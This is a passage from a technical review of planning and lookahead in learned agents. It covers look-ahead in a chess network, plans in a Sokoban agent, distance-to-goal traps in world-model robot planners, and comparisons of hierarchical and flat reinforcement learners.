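- **Replacing activations.** The researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as one pawn, so that the correct first move no longer worked. They copied the activations for one square from this altered position into the network's calculation for the original. Copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's own square, the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.
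- **Cutting a connection.** One component in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This did more damage than removing the component's 4,095 other connections together.
- **Reading out the move.** A simple probe, a small model trained on the network's activations, identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

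The first two tests matter most, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Together these two tests show that the network's choice of first move depends on information about a later move. They don't show how common this is in ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to take a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

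*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles. Replacing activations on the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes could still detect the seventh move, the player's fourth, but with low accuracy, and Cruz places the network's lookahead limit near that move. The network's range also varied with the pattern of moves, so it has no fixed lookahead H.

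Cruz also tested the network on 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it compares alternatives. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Correct moves that the network discards

The network can find a good move internally but not play it. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move that the same Leela network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the readout from an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. When they repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, they still found look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

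The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

Safe play resembles a proxy goal here because it usually goes with winning, and the network prefers it even where its own calculations point to a better move. The training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so it didn't favour safe play in these positions. But a bias towards certain moves is weaker than the pursuit of a goal, and the puzzles were selected because the bias failed in them. Leela's value network rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases, so comparing the two positions one move ahead would usually correct the error.

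The chess experiments show that predicted moves influence the current choice, but not that the network treats the position after the third move as a subgoal with its own value. To test that, researchers would have to leave the third move available, stop it from leading to a win, and see whether the network still played toward it. The altered positions in the study by Jenner and colleagues can't settle this, because the researchers kept only those in which Leela no longer chose the original first move.

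### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, is closer to a test of subgoals. The player can't pull a box, so the order of pushes matters and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without a world model or built-in search. The agent's network repeats its internal calculations several times before each action.

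Probes trained on the activations for each square predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a route across the board. Each prediction concerns the next such step or push, however many moves away it is, so the plan has no fixed depth in moves. The plan became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute.

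To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to represent the longer route. The agent often took that route. This is stronger evidence that it used the plans than a successful probe, because changing the represented plan changed the behaviour.

The plan contains subgoals in the sense that it includes intermediate results the agent needs, such as a box on a particular square. But the intervention changed the route without separating a box's position from its purpose. The usual rewards in this version of Sokoban make the two harder to separate, because they reward the agent for putting each box in place even when that doesn't help it finish the level. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a marked square and loses 1 for pushing it off, so pushing a box back and forth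 earns nothing. Completing the level earns a larger reward.

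## Robot planners that use learned world models

A robot usually has to learn what its actions do, unlike a chess program, which searches with exact rules. Engineers often specify the robot's goal with a picture of the finished task, such as an open drawer. The planner predicts a few steps ahead and chooses actions that bring the scene closer to the picture. Closeness to the picture is a proxy for progress, and the planner can choose the wrong actions by relying on it, even when every prediction is correct.

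### Planning towards a picture

The planner repeats four steps:

1. An encoder, a neural network that condenses an image into a list of numbers, converts the current camera image and the goal image. These lists are called latent states.
2. The planner draws candidate action sequences at random. For each one, another network, the predictor, estimates the latent state after every action.
3. The planner measures how close the imagined states come to the goal's latent state, and uses the cross-entropy method to search for sequences that come closer.
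4. The robot executes the start of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

These planners have no rewards to add up, so they use the distance to the goal as the leaf value. Leaf values lead to good choices if they rank states correctly, and distance does so only if useful actions always reduce it. But a robot may have to move its gripper away from its final position to grasp an object, for example, which increases the distance. An agent that learns values from experience can discover that this detour helps it reach the goal, but the distance is a fixed formula, so a planner that relies on it makes the same mistake however often it fails.

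### How far ahead the distance is useful

The rollout length, or lookahead H, is the number of steps the planner simulates. The target distance is the number of steps an expert takes to get from the current state to the target. The two can differ, as when a planner simulates five steps and compares the result with a target twenty steps away.

Alrasheed and colleagues varied both lengths in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. An expert program typically takes about 33 steps to finish one of their sixteen tasks. They built world models on five encoders that other researchers had trained on general images or video. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 were trained to predict the latent states of video, VideoMAEv2 to reconstruct pixels, and VideoPrism to match videos with text. DINOv2 was trained on still images.

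The test starts at a point in an expert's demonstration. The model scores the expert's next actions and 100 random action sequences by how close each comes to the scene the expert reached some steps later. The result is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's, so lower is better and guessing gives 50%. The plannable range is the longest target distance tested at which this percentage averages 10% or less.

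The table gives the percentages for V-JEPA 2.1 on four tasks with doors and drawers.

| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With five imagined steps, the plannable range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five for the other three encoders. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range. Training V-JEPA 2.1's predictor on five-step predictions instead of single steps raised its range from five to ten, but training on longer sequences didn't raise it further. Only a longer rollout extended the range beyond ten steps.

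The 10% threshold is a matter of choice, and random actions are easy to beat. The encoders differed much more when the researchers used slightly altered expert actions as the alternatives. With the rollout and the target both at twenty steps, 13% of the alternatives beat the expert actions with V-JEPA 2.1, and 35% did with VideoPrism. Recordings from a real robot gave ranges of zero to five recorded frames, but nobody used these models to control that robot.

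The distance becomes an unreliable score in two ways when the target is too far off. Often the candidates score nearly the same, much as all the actions tied in the early cells of the corridor. On one task, the gap between the best score and the average shrank from 40% of the average to 3% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The ranking can also reverse. On a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps ahead, the ranking was worse than chance, with about 75% of the random sequences scoring better than the expert's.

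### Perfect predictions do not remove the problem

To rule out poor predictions as the cause, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator that runs the tasks. For each candidate set of actions, the planner saved the simulator's state, tried them, recorded the exact outcome and restored the saved state. It then scored the candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from where they should be.

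The planner still planned five steps ahead. With perfect prediction, it succeeded in 92% of episodes across the sixteen tasks when targets were five steps ahead on an expert's route, but in only 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at the longer distance, so perfect prediction made almost no difference there.

A further test changed only the rollout, lengthening it from five steps to twenty on eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead. The planner tried fewer candidates, so the total computation stayed the same. Success rose from 4% to 46% with the simulator and from 17% to 29% with the learned model.

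The learned model's 17% was higher than the simulator's 4%, although its predictions were worse. The two planners measured distance differently, one between latent states and the other between physical positions. This difference also affects the result, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate prediction error. The fall from 92% to 41% doesn't have this problem, because the model and the distance measure stayed the same.

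### Replanning, longer rollouts and subgoals

Alrasheed and colleagues then compared ways to complete whole tasks with the learned model. Each row covers 320 episodes.

| What the planner sees | Target | Steps imagined | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first image | Finished task | 5 | 23% |
| A new image after every step | Finished task | 5 | 30% |
| A new image after every step | Finished task | 30 | 47% |
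| A new image after every step | Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 | 76% |

New images helped only a little when the planner imagined five steps ahead, because replanning doesn't extend its range. They helped more when it imagined thirty steps, about the length of a typical task. The 47% in the table and the 30% above it are results from the same amount of computation. With six times as much computation, the thirty-step planner reached 52% with new images and 36% with only the first image.

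The subgoals came from an expert that had already solved the same episode, with every object in the same place. The planner therefore received part of the solution, and its 76% success rate shows how well it can do if something can supply nearby subgoals. Success also depended on the trained model. In a smaller test, an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

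Even the picture of the finished task came from the same episode. When the picture came from a different episode, where the objects could be in different places, the five-step planner succeeded in 25% of episodes and the thirty-step planner in 32%. The longer rollout improved results on seven tasks and worsened them on five.

### A planner that never moves

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that scoring plans by distance to the goal can stop a planner completely. The agent lives on the U-shaped curve (s, s²). Each action increases s by any amount from 0 to 1/8, so a plan of five actions can raise s by at most 5/8. The planner predicts perfectly and always finds the best-scoring five-action plan.

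The goal is at s = 2, high on the right arm of the U. Suppose the agent starts at s = −1.5 on the left arm. It can reach the goal by following the curve down to the bottom and up the other side. The planner, however, scores each endpoint by its squared straight-line distance from the goal:

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)².

| s | Point on the curve | D(s) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (start) | (−1.5, 2.25) | 12.25 + 3.06 = 15.31 |
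| −1 | (−1, 1) | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| −0.875 (furthest it can get in one plan) | (−0.875, 0.77) | 8.27 + 10.46 = 18.73 |

Every movement within reach increases the distance, so the best plan is to stay still. The agent then faces the same choice again and never moves. This happens from every starting point between −1.5 and −1. If the agent can also move backwards, it retreats to s = −1.71 and stays there.

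The distance keeps growing until about s = −0.29, where it peaks at 20.58, and then falls to zero at the goal. A longer lookahead would solve the problem if it reached past this peak to a point where the distance is smaller than at the start. From s = −1.5 that takes 17 actions, which bring the agent to s = 0.625, where the distance is 14.92. The goal is 28 actions away, so the lookahead doesn't need to reach it.

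Nearby targets also solve the problem. Liu and colleagues place them at s = −0.875, −0.25, 0.375, 1, 1.625 and 2. Each is at most 0.625 beyond the last, so the planner can always reach the next one exactly. It reaches the goal in six plans, using the same predictions and search.

Roboticists knew of similar traps decades ago. In the potential-field method, a robot moves downhill on a function that is lowest at the goal, and it can get stuck in a dip elsewhere. The new proof shows that such traps can remain even when the world model and the short search are both perfect. The proof uses a curve built to contain a trap, so it doesn't show how often traps occur in practice.

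### Targets from recorded routes

Liu and colleagues tested nearby targets with LeWM, a world model that other researchers had trained on four simulated tasks. Their method, Anchored Planning, needs no further training. It searches the recordings that came with the model for a stretch that starts like the current scene and ends like the goal, then uses the frame five actions into that stretch as its target. After executing up to five actions, it searches for a new, shorter stretch. Liu and colleagues removed the test episodes from the recordings.

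Each task had 128 episodes, with goals 100 to 150 actions away. The planners in the first and last columns of results simulated five actions ahead, while LeWM's own planner simulated 25.

| Task | Aiming at the final goal | LeWM's own planner | Aiming at recorded frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 7.0% | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2.3% | 7.0% | 69.5% |
| Positioning a two-jointed arm | 25.8% | 66.4% | 75.8% |
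| Moving between two rooms | 1.6% | 17.2% | 46.9% |
| Mean | 9.2% | 26.6% | 59.8% |

Of the 305 successful runs towards recorded frames, 266 involved a detour. Liu and colleagues counted a detour when the error rose above its previous minimum by at least half the margin allowed for success. For the cube, this meant moving at least 2 cm further from its goal than its closest point so far. A planner that aims at the final goal scores such moves as steps backwards and tends to reject them. A clumsy route would also count as a detour, so some of the detours may have been unnecessary.

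When the planner aimed at the final goal, all 119 failures with the cube ended with almost no movement, as did 100 of the 125 with the T-shaped block. The proof predicts this behaviour, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Only a third of those in the two rooms ended this way, and none of those with the arm, which kept moving without reaching the goal.

More search didn't help much, because it only makes the planner better at finding the lowest score, and staying still has the lowest score on the curve. The planner succeeded in an average of 9.2% of episodes when it aimed at the final goal and made 9,002 predictions per decision, but in about 30% when it aimed at recorded targets and made only 602. Similarly, Alrasheed and colleagues tried ten times as many candidates on three tasks their planner had never solved, and it still had no successes in 60 episodes.

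LeWM's own planner benefited from its longer lookahead when the arm's goal was only 50 actions away. It succeeded in 95.3% of episodes, compared with 81.3% for Anchored Planning.

Mean success was highest, at 69.9%, when targets were three actions ahead, a spacing shorter than the rollout. It was 43.0% with targets one action ahead and 54.1% with targets ten ahead.

Much of the benefit comes from having good recordings. If they include actions as well as images, a robot can copy the actions from the best-matching stretch. Copying succeeded in 83.0% of episodes on average, more than planning towards recorded frames, although planning did better with the T-shaped block. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a distant target was limiting the planner's performance than that a robot with such recordings needs this planner.

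Anchored Planning also needs an estimate of how much of the route remains. In the experiments, it received the number of actions between the start and the goal in the original recording. A variant that chose among recorded action sequences fell from 83.8% to 9.6% when it kept searching for full-length stretches instead of shorter ones.

### Learning a value for the last imagined state

A planner can also use a learned value instead of the distance to the goal. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced one such method, TD-MPC. It predicts five steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses a learned value, Q, as the leaf value. The agent learns Q by temporal-difference learning from the rewards it receives, without demonstrations or goal images. If a detour has led to reward before, Q can rise along the detour even while the distance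 to the goal grows.

Hansen and colleagues also tested a planner that used a perfect simulator and looked ten steps ahead but had no terminal value. It did well on walking and running tasks and failed on tasks with sparse rewards. The failures fit the limit described for the corridor, though the planner also tried fewer candidates than TD-MPC.

A terminal value doesn't help the agent find its first reward. TD-MPC learned more slowly than two competing methods on a task where the reward is hard to find, and Hansen and colleagues suggested adding better exploration.

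The learned values can be too high or too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) examined a later version, TD-MPC2, on a task in which a simulated dog runs. An agent trained without planning gave almost the same low value to every episode of a much stronger agent, probably because it had never experienced such high returns. Training with the planner made these errors much smaller.

Planning during training can also cause overestimates, according to *TD-M(PC)²*. The value function estimates the returns of a separate policy network, but the planner chooses the agent's actions. As the planner's choices diverge from the policy network's, the agent collects little data about what the policy network would do, so the overestimates go uncorrected.

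*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a version of this approach for robot control that learns several value functions together. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies a learned value to every point on the imagined path, not only the last. It notes that earlier methods needed either a map, which a vehicle on unfamiliar ground may not have, or extensive training with a learned reward model.

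### Learning to predict the next subgoal

A network can also learn to propose the targets. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) trained one on successful demonstrations of the task with the T-shaped block. Given the current latent state, it predicts the latent state 25 steps later. LeWM then searches for actions that lead to that state. The demonstrations don't need to include actions, because LeWM already predicts what actions do.

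| Test with the T-shaped block | LeWM alone | With predicted subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Last 25 steps of a demonstration | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| Last 75 steps | 3.5% | 91.8% |
| Random start | 0% | 82.4% |

The subgoal network helps when the goal lies beyond the planner's 25-step lookahead. The comparison is less fair for random starts, because LeWM without the network had to plan toward the final image of a randomly chosen demonstration, while the subgoal network had learned the task from thousands of successful examples.

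With only 200 carefully selected demonstrations, the method succeeded in 76.2% of random starts. Some failures came from predicted subgoals in which the robot was missing. In others, the subgoal looked right but the robot drifted away from it. The results cover a single task with a fixed goal, and Masip and colleagues call them preliminary. The network doesn't need a goal image because all its demonstrations lead to that goal, so a different goal would require different demonstrations.

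Liu and colleagues also trained a more flexible network that takes the goal image as an additional input. On all four tasks, its predictions were closer than the retrieved frames to the frames that actually came next. Yet it led to slightly lower mean success (55.7% compared with 59.8%), doing better on two tasks and worse on the other two. Accuracy in predicting the next frame is therefore a poor guide to how useful a target will be.

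### Without demonstrations or recorded routes

Each source of guidance has its own requirement when a robot faces a new task.

| Guidance | Where it comes from | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expert subgoals (Alrasheed and colleagues) | An expert's solution of the same episode | An expert that can already solve it |
| Recorded frames (Liu and colleagues) | Recordings used to train the world model | Recordings of similar routes |
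| Predicted subgoals (Masip and colleagues) | Successful demonstrations | Demonstrations that reach the new goal |
| Terminal values (Hansen and colleagues) | The agent's own rewards | A reward the agent can find |

DreamCan, another method for finding subgoals, also starts from demonstrations. Without any of this guidance, the planner can use only the distance to the goal, and its only option is to look further ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues describe finding subgoals without an expert as an open problem for the models they tested.

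In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019), Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues found subgoals without demonstrations. They first trained a policy to reach many goals from random starting points, along with a value function that estimates how close the policy will get to a given state in a given number of steps. The planner then searched for a chain of subgoals, each of which the policy could reach from the one before.

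In one test, the agent had to get around a U-shaped wall, so it could not reach the goal by heading straight for it. The planner chose three subgoals for this 100-step task, and the agent ended much closer to the goal than with the other methods tested. In a longer maze task of 600 steps, the planner used eleven subgoals and got a simulated four-legged robot to the goal, which none of the other methods did.

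When the planner could choose any image as a subgoal, the search also found meaningless images that the value function wrongly rated as easy to reach. These ratings were a proxy for reachability and were reliable only for images like those in training. Nasiriany and colleagues corrected this by restricting the search to latent states that were likely to represent real scenes. Their agents trained from random starting points, which gave them experience of many parts of the environment. The paper largely leaves open how a robot that always starts in the same place would gather enough experience to judge which distant states it can reach.

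## Comparisons of hierarchical and flat learners

The robot planners that did best had nearby targets, but those targets mostly came from experts or recordings. A hierarchical learner has an upper level that must choose its own targets, while a flat learner has only one level. Researchers have run both kinds on the same tasks to find out whether the extra level helps, and why.

The learners in these comparisons act on learned values or imitate recordings. They have no lookahead because they don't simulate the future. Distant rewards are still a problem, because their value has to pass back through the states in between and can arrive late or distorted.

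### Options and goal-setting hierarchies

Most hierarchical learners follow one of two designs. In the first, the upper level chooses among options. An option is a reusable skill with a rule for where it may start, a policy, and a rule for when it ends. For example, "walk to the door" can start anywhere in a room and ends at the door. Early work relied on people to design the options. Learning them has proved difficult because, without extra constraints, learned options often end after every step, or a single option runs for the whole episode.

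In the second design, a goal-setting hierarchy, there is only one lower-level policy, and it takes a target state as an input. The upper level can ask for any state, so nobody has to list the skills in advance. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a well-known learner of this kind, HIRO. It works as follows:

1. Every c steps, the upper level observes the state and outputs a subgoal, expressed as a change. For a robot at position (0, 0), the subgoal might be "move by (3, 4)".
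2. At each step, the lower level receives the current state and the change that remains, and it chooses an action, such as a set of joint torques. If the robot moves to (1, 1), the remaining change is (2, 3), so the target itself stays in place.
3. The lower level receives a reward equal to minus the distance to the target. At (1, 1) that is −√13, or about −3.6.
4. After c steps, HIRO adds up the c rewards from the environment and stores the sum with the starting state, the subgoal and the final state. The upper level learns from this record as if it were a single step.

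The upper level's estimate for a subgoal g in state s moves towards

(sum of c rewards) + γQ(s′, g′),

where s′ is the state c steps later and g′ is the subgoal the upper level would choose there. This is a temporal-difference update with longer steps. The lower level never receives the task's reward, so getting close to the subgoal is its whole task, however useless the subgoal may be.

Old records go out of date because the lower level keeps learning. Early in training, the upper level may set a subgoal of five metres east while the robot moves one metre north. A trained lower level would go east, so the record no longer shows what that subgoal leads to. HIRO therefore replaces the old subgoal with one that would make the current lower level likely to repeat the recorded actions, here perhaps "one metre north". It compares ten candidates, including the original subgoal and the change that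 actually occurred.

In the thirteen-cell corridor, an upper level that acts every four steps makes three decisions between cell 0 and cell 12. If its subgoals are cells 4, 8 and 12, value reaches cell 0 after three successful runs, compared with twelve for one-step TD learning. But a flat learner with four-step returns also needs three runs, so faster learning from reward is not by itself a reason to add a level.

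### Four possible explanations

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) asked why hierarchical agents were solving tasks on which flat agents made no progress. This was puzzling because when an agent observes the full state, some flat policy is always optimal, so a hierarchy can't represent any better behaviour.

The comparison used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In AntMaze, the ant walks around a U-shaped corridor to the far end. In AntPush, it must first push a block out of its way. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it pushes a small block to a target. The hierarchical agents were HIRO, a variant of HIRO that relabels goals differently, and an agent that uses options. Over 10 million training steps, the hierarchical agents learned to do well, while flat agents made almost no progress, even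 with multi-step returns.

The paper sorts the explanations from earlier work into four hypotheses. Each concerns either how the agent trains or how it explores, and either the duration or the meaning of the upper level's actions.

| | Actions last several steps | Actions are meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward passes back in fewer updates | Positions predict later reward better than joint torques do |
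| Exploration | A random choice lasts long enough to take the ant somewhere | Random choices vary the ant's destination instead of its joint movements |

A random walk shows why longer actions help exploration. After 100 independent steps left or right, the walker is typically about 10 steps from where it started. If it instead makes ten random choices and keeps to each for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

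### Separating training from exploration

HIRO normally uses the same interval, ten steps here, for gathering experience and for training. Nachum and colleagues varied the interval for each separately.

The training interval mattered most in AntMaze and AntPush, where an interval of one step did much worse than longer ones. Increasing the interval further did not consistently help. The exploration interval had no visible effect in AntMaze, but longer intervals tended to work better in the other three tasks. Even with a new subgoal at every step, HIRO often made progress that flat agents did not, so the duration of the upper level's actions explained only part of the difference between them.

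The next experiment tested whether the hierarchy makes learning easier once the agent has good experience. Alongside HIRO, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent that chose joint torques directly. It drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If the upper level's actions made values easier to learn, HIRO should still have done better than the shadow agent.

With three-step returns, the shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO on every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. Multi-step returns mattered especially in AntMaze and AntPush, but flat agents that used them still failed when they had only their own experience to learn from. The shadow agent also had HIRO's experience, which included places worth learning about.

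The researchers then tried to get the same experience without a hierarchy, in two ways:

- **Explore & Exploit** uses two flat agents. One learns to maximize the task's reward and the other learns to reach randomly chosen goals. Every few steps, the program picks which of them controls the ant, choosing the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** uses five flat agents that all learn from the task's reward. Every few steps, the program hands control to one of them at random.

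Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble both used three-step returns and came close to HIRO's performance, except that Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble fell short in AntPush. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Neither method has an upper level that learns which subgoal to set.

Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration, and that multi-step returns accounted for most of the rest. Meaningful actions helped exploration but had a negligible effect on training. HIRO and both replacements did worse when their neural networks shared most of their parts, so even the "flat" learners here use several networks with different functions.

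The study's design limits how far its conclusion extends. The researchers averaged five training runs per setting, used the same robot throughout, and tested only hierarchies with a fixed interval. They also set HIRO to express its subgoals as horizontal positions, which made the comparison cleaner but gave the agent useful knowledge about what to explore. They didn't test whether a learned lower level helps with a new task, another common argument for hierarchy.

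Jong, Hester and Stone had reported similar results in 2008. They tested options in small grid worlds and found that exploration was a key benefit, but only with specially designed options and a good deal of prior knowledge about the task. Most of the other gains came from experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, and a flat agent with replay did just as well. By 2019 nearly every agent used replay, so the later study examined the advantage that hierarchical agents still had over flat agents with replay.

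### A billion recorded steps

If hierarchy mainly improves exploration, it should matter much less when the agent doesn't explore. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents only on fixed datasets, which is called offline reinforcement learning. All the methods learned from the same data, so none could gain by collecting better data.

The agents were tested on four simulated tasks: arranging eight cubes with a robot arm, using the arm to solve two "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The agent must be able to reach any goal state from any other. The datasets contained up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size, in which scripts walked around the maze, moved cubes or pressed buttons at random. To rule out other difficulties, the researchers gave the agents exact states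 instead of images and left out test goals unlike anything in the data.

None of four standard flat methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on data from the same scripts, so that data seems to cover what an agent needs. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem, and neither did longer training or changes to seven other settings.

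Park and colleagues blamed the length of the tasks. But eight cubes also allow far more arrangements than two, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

### The combination lock

A simpler test varies length more directly. The agent starts at one end of a row of states. In each state, the correct action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. The correct actions are assigned at random, so the agent has to learn each one separately. The researchers compared one-step TD learning with 64-step returns on rows of 256 to 4,096 states. The data covered every part of the row evenly, and each method used whichever of two kinds of dataset suited it better.

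The one-step learner's performance fell faster with length. To find out why, the researchers measured the TD error and the value error, the gap between an estimate and the true value. Both learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's value errors were much larger and grew with distance from the end.

Suppose every estimate differs from its target by 0.1, always in the same direction. With one-step updates, the value of a state 512 steps from the end depends on a chain of 512 estimates, so it is off by about 51. With 64-step returns, the chain has only eight estimates, and the value is off by 0.8. The TD errors are 0.1 in both cases, so an agent that checked only those errors could not detect the difference.

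In the first state, the correct action is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, because the wrong one leaves the agent in place and wastes a step. An error of 51 in both values doesn't change their ranking, but a small difference between the two errors can reverse it. Larger networks and other training settings brought little or no improvement, though Park and colleagues can't rule out that a one-step learner would succeed with far more computation.

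### Shortening values and shortening policies

Park and colleagues distinguish two lengths that a learner can reduce. The value horizon is the number of updates between a state and the goal. The policy horizon is the distance between the agent and the target it is trying to reach. A flat policy has to choose the right first move towards every distant goal, while a lower-level policy only has to choose moves towards a nearby subgoal.

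Multi-step returns shorten the value horizon and leave the policy flat. Adding them to SAC+BC, a flat method that favours high-value actions while staying close to the recorded ones, improved results on many of the tasks. The two versions had the same network size and, apart from the multi-step returns, the same training objective.

To shorten only the policy horizon, the researchers trained two levels purely by imitation. The upper level predicted a state that occurred some steps later in the recordings, and the lower level predicted the action that led towards it. This also greatly improved on flat imitation, but on a different set of tasks. With the eight cubes, methods with a flat policy had trouble succeeding even occasionally.

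SHARSA, the method the paper proposes, shortens both. During training it learns three things from segments of n recorded steps:

1. An upper-level policy imitates the recordings by proposing states that they reached after n steps, given the current state and the goal.
2. A lower-level policy imitates the recorded actions that led to such a state.
3. A value function scores each proposed state. Its target is the sum of n discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the state at the end of the segment.

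To act, SHARSA samples several subgoals from the upper-level policy and passes the one with the highest value to the lower level. Because these subgoals imitate recorded states, SHARSA is less likely to choose an impossible state that the value function overestimates, a problem Nasiriany and colleagues encountered in their robot planner. A variant, double SHARSA, also samples several actions and chooses among them by value.

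SHARSA and its variant were the only methods in the study with non-trivial success on all four tasks. None of the methods mastered all four, and more data did not always improve the results. A two-level hierarchy shortens the chain of updates only by a fixed factor, so errors can still build up on long enough tasks.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The 2019 and 2025 results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the ant tasks, flat agents had to find the reward themselves and mostly failed. Better exploration therefore brought the largest gain, and any further advantage of hierarchy would have been hard to detect until the agents had useful experience. Park and colleagues gave their agents that experience from the start, which exposed errors that build up while an agent learns from it.

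Multi-step returns helped flat agents in both studies, but the results differ on whether a flat policy is good enough once it has good data. In one study, the shadow agent, a flat learner trained with multi-step returns on experience collected by another agent, nearly matched HIRO. In the other, SAC+BC with multi-step returns was also a flat learner trained on experience it had not collected, but a flat policy was not enough for the task with eight cubes.

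The most likely reason is that the later tasks require more of the policy. An agent that may have to put eight cubes into any arrangement has many more first moves to learn than an ant moving down a corridor. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is an inference, because the two studies also used different robots, networks and training methods, and neither varied the number of goals while keeping everything else fixed.

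### When a shorter horizon changes the task

An agent that learns from short segments may learn the wrong thing if the segments leave out something important. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in January, give an example small enough to check by hand. At each step the agent can be greedy and earn 1, or be patient and earn 0. If it has ever been greedy, it pays a large penalty at the end. With four choices and a penalty of 10, the totals are:

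| Policy | First four rewards | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 4 | −10 | −6 |
| Always patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that adds up only the first four rewards prefers the greedy option, however much data it has. Its estimates for those four steps are exactly right, but it is solving a different task, which ignores later rewards. Raising the penalty can make the mistake arbitrarily bad without changing the learner's choice.

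The example is an objection to truncated returns, which leave out everything after the segment. Park's multi-step targets add an estimated value for the last state, just as a planner adds a leaf value. If that value is −10 after any greedy choice, the totals are −6 for greed and 0 for patience, and the learner chooses patience. This works only if the state records whether the agent has been greedy and the data include what greed leads to. Nidadala and Guthi also describe a learner whose segments all begin after a decisive first choice, so it cannot learn from them which choice was better, however many it has.

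Park and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in their method. Multi-step returns rely on the implicit assumption that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each short segment, because the estimated value of the first action depends on what the recorded agent did next.

Two recordings starting in cell 4 of the corridor show the effect at γ = 0.9, with correct values for the final cells. In one, the agent moves right to cell 5, then moves back and forth and is in cell 4 again after four moves. In the other, it moves left to cell 3 and then right three times to cell 6.

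| First move | Cell after four moves | Four-step target | True value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 0.314 | 0.478 |
| Left | 6 | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The four-step targets favour moving left, although moving right is better. This distortion cancels out over many recordings if the later moves are equally good on average after either first move, but not if one first move tends to come from a more careless demonstrator. Longer segments therefore reduce the number of value estimates that build on one another, but make the targets depend more on what the recorded agent did. Double SHARSA partly relaxes the assumption of equally good later moves, because it also uses values to choose among the lower level's actions.

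### Correcting the upper level's values

A hierarchy can also fail because its upper level sets bad subgoals. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this in HIQL, a hierarchical offline learner that uses a single value function to train both levels. They kept its lower level and replaced the upper one with an oracle that always chose the next maze cell on the shortest route as the subgoal. HIQL succeeded in less than 20% of attempts on many of the eight maze tasks. With the oracle, success rose to about 90%.

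So the lower level could already reach nearby subgoals, but the upper level was choosing the wrong ones. The researchers traced this to the value function, which they checked along an expert's routes. Values should rise steadily towards the goal. HIQL's values did so near the goal, but further away they often went up and down, so a later state on the route could have a lower value than an earlier one.

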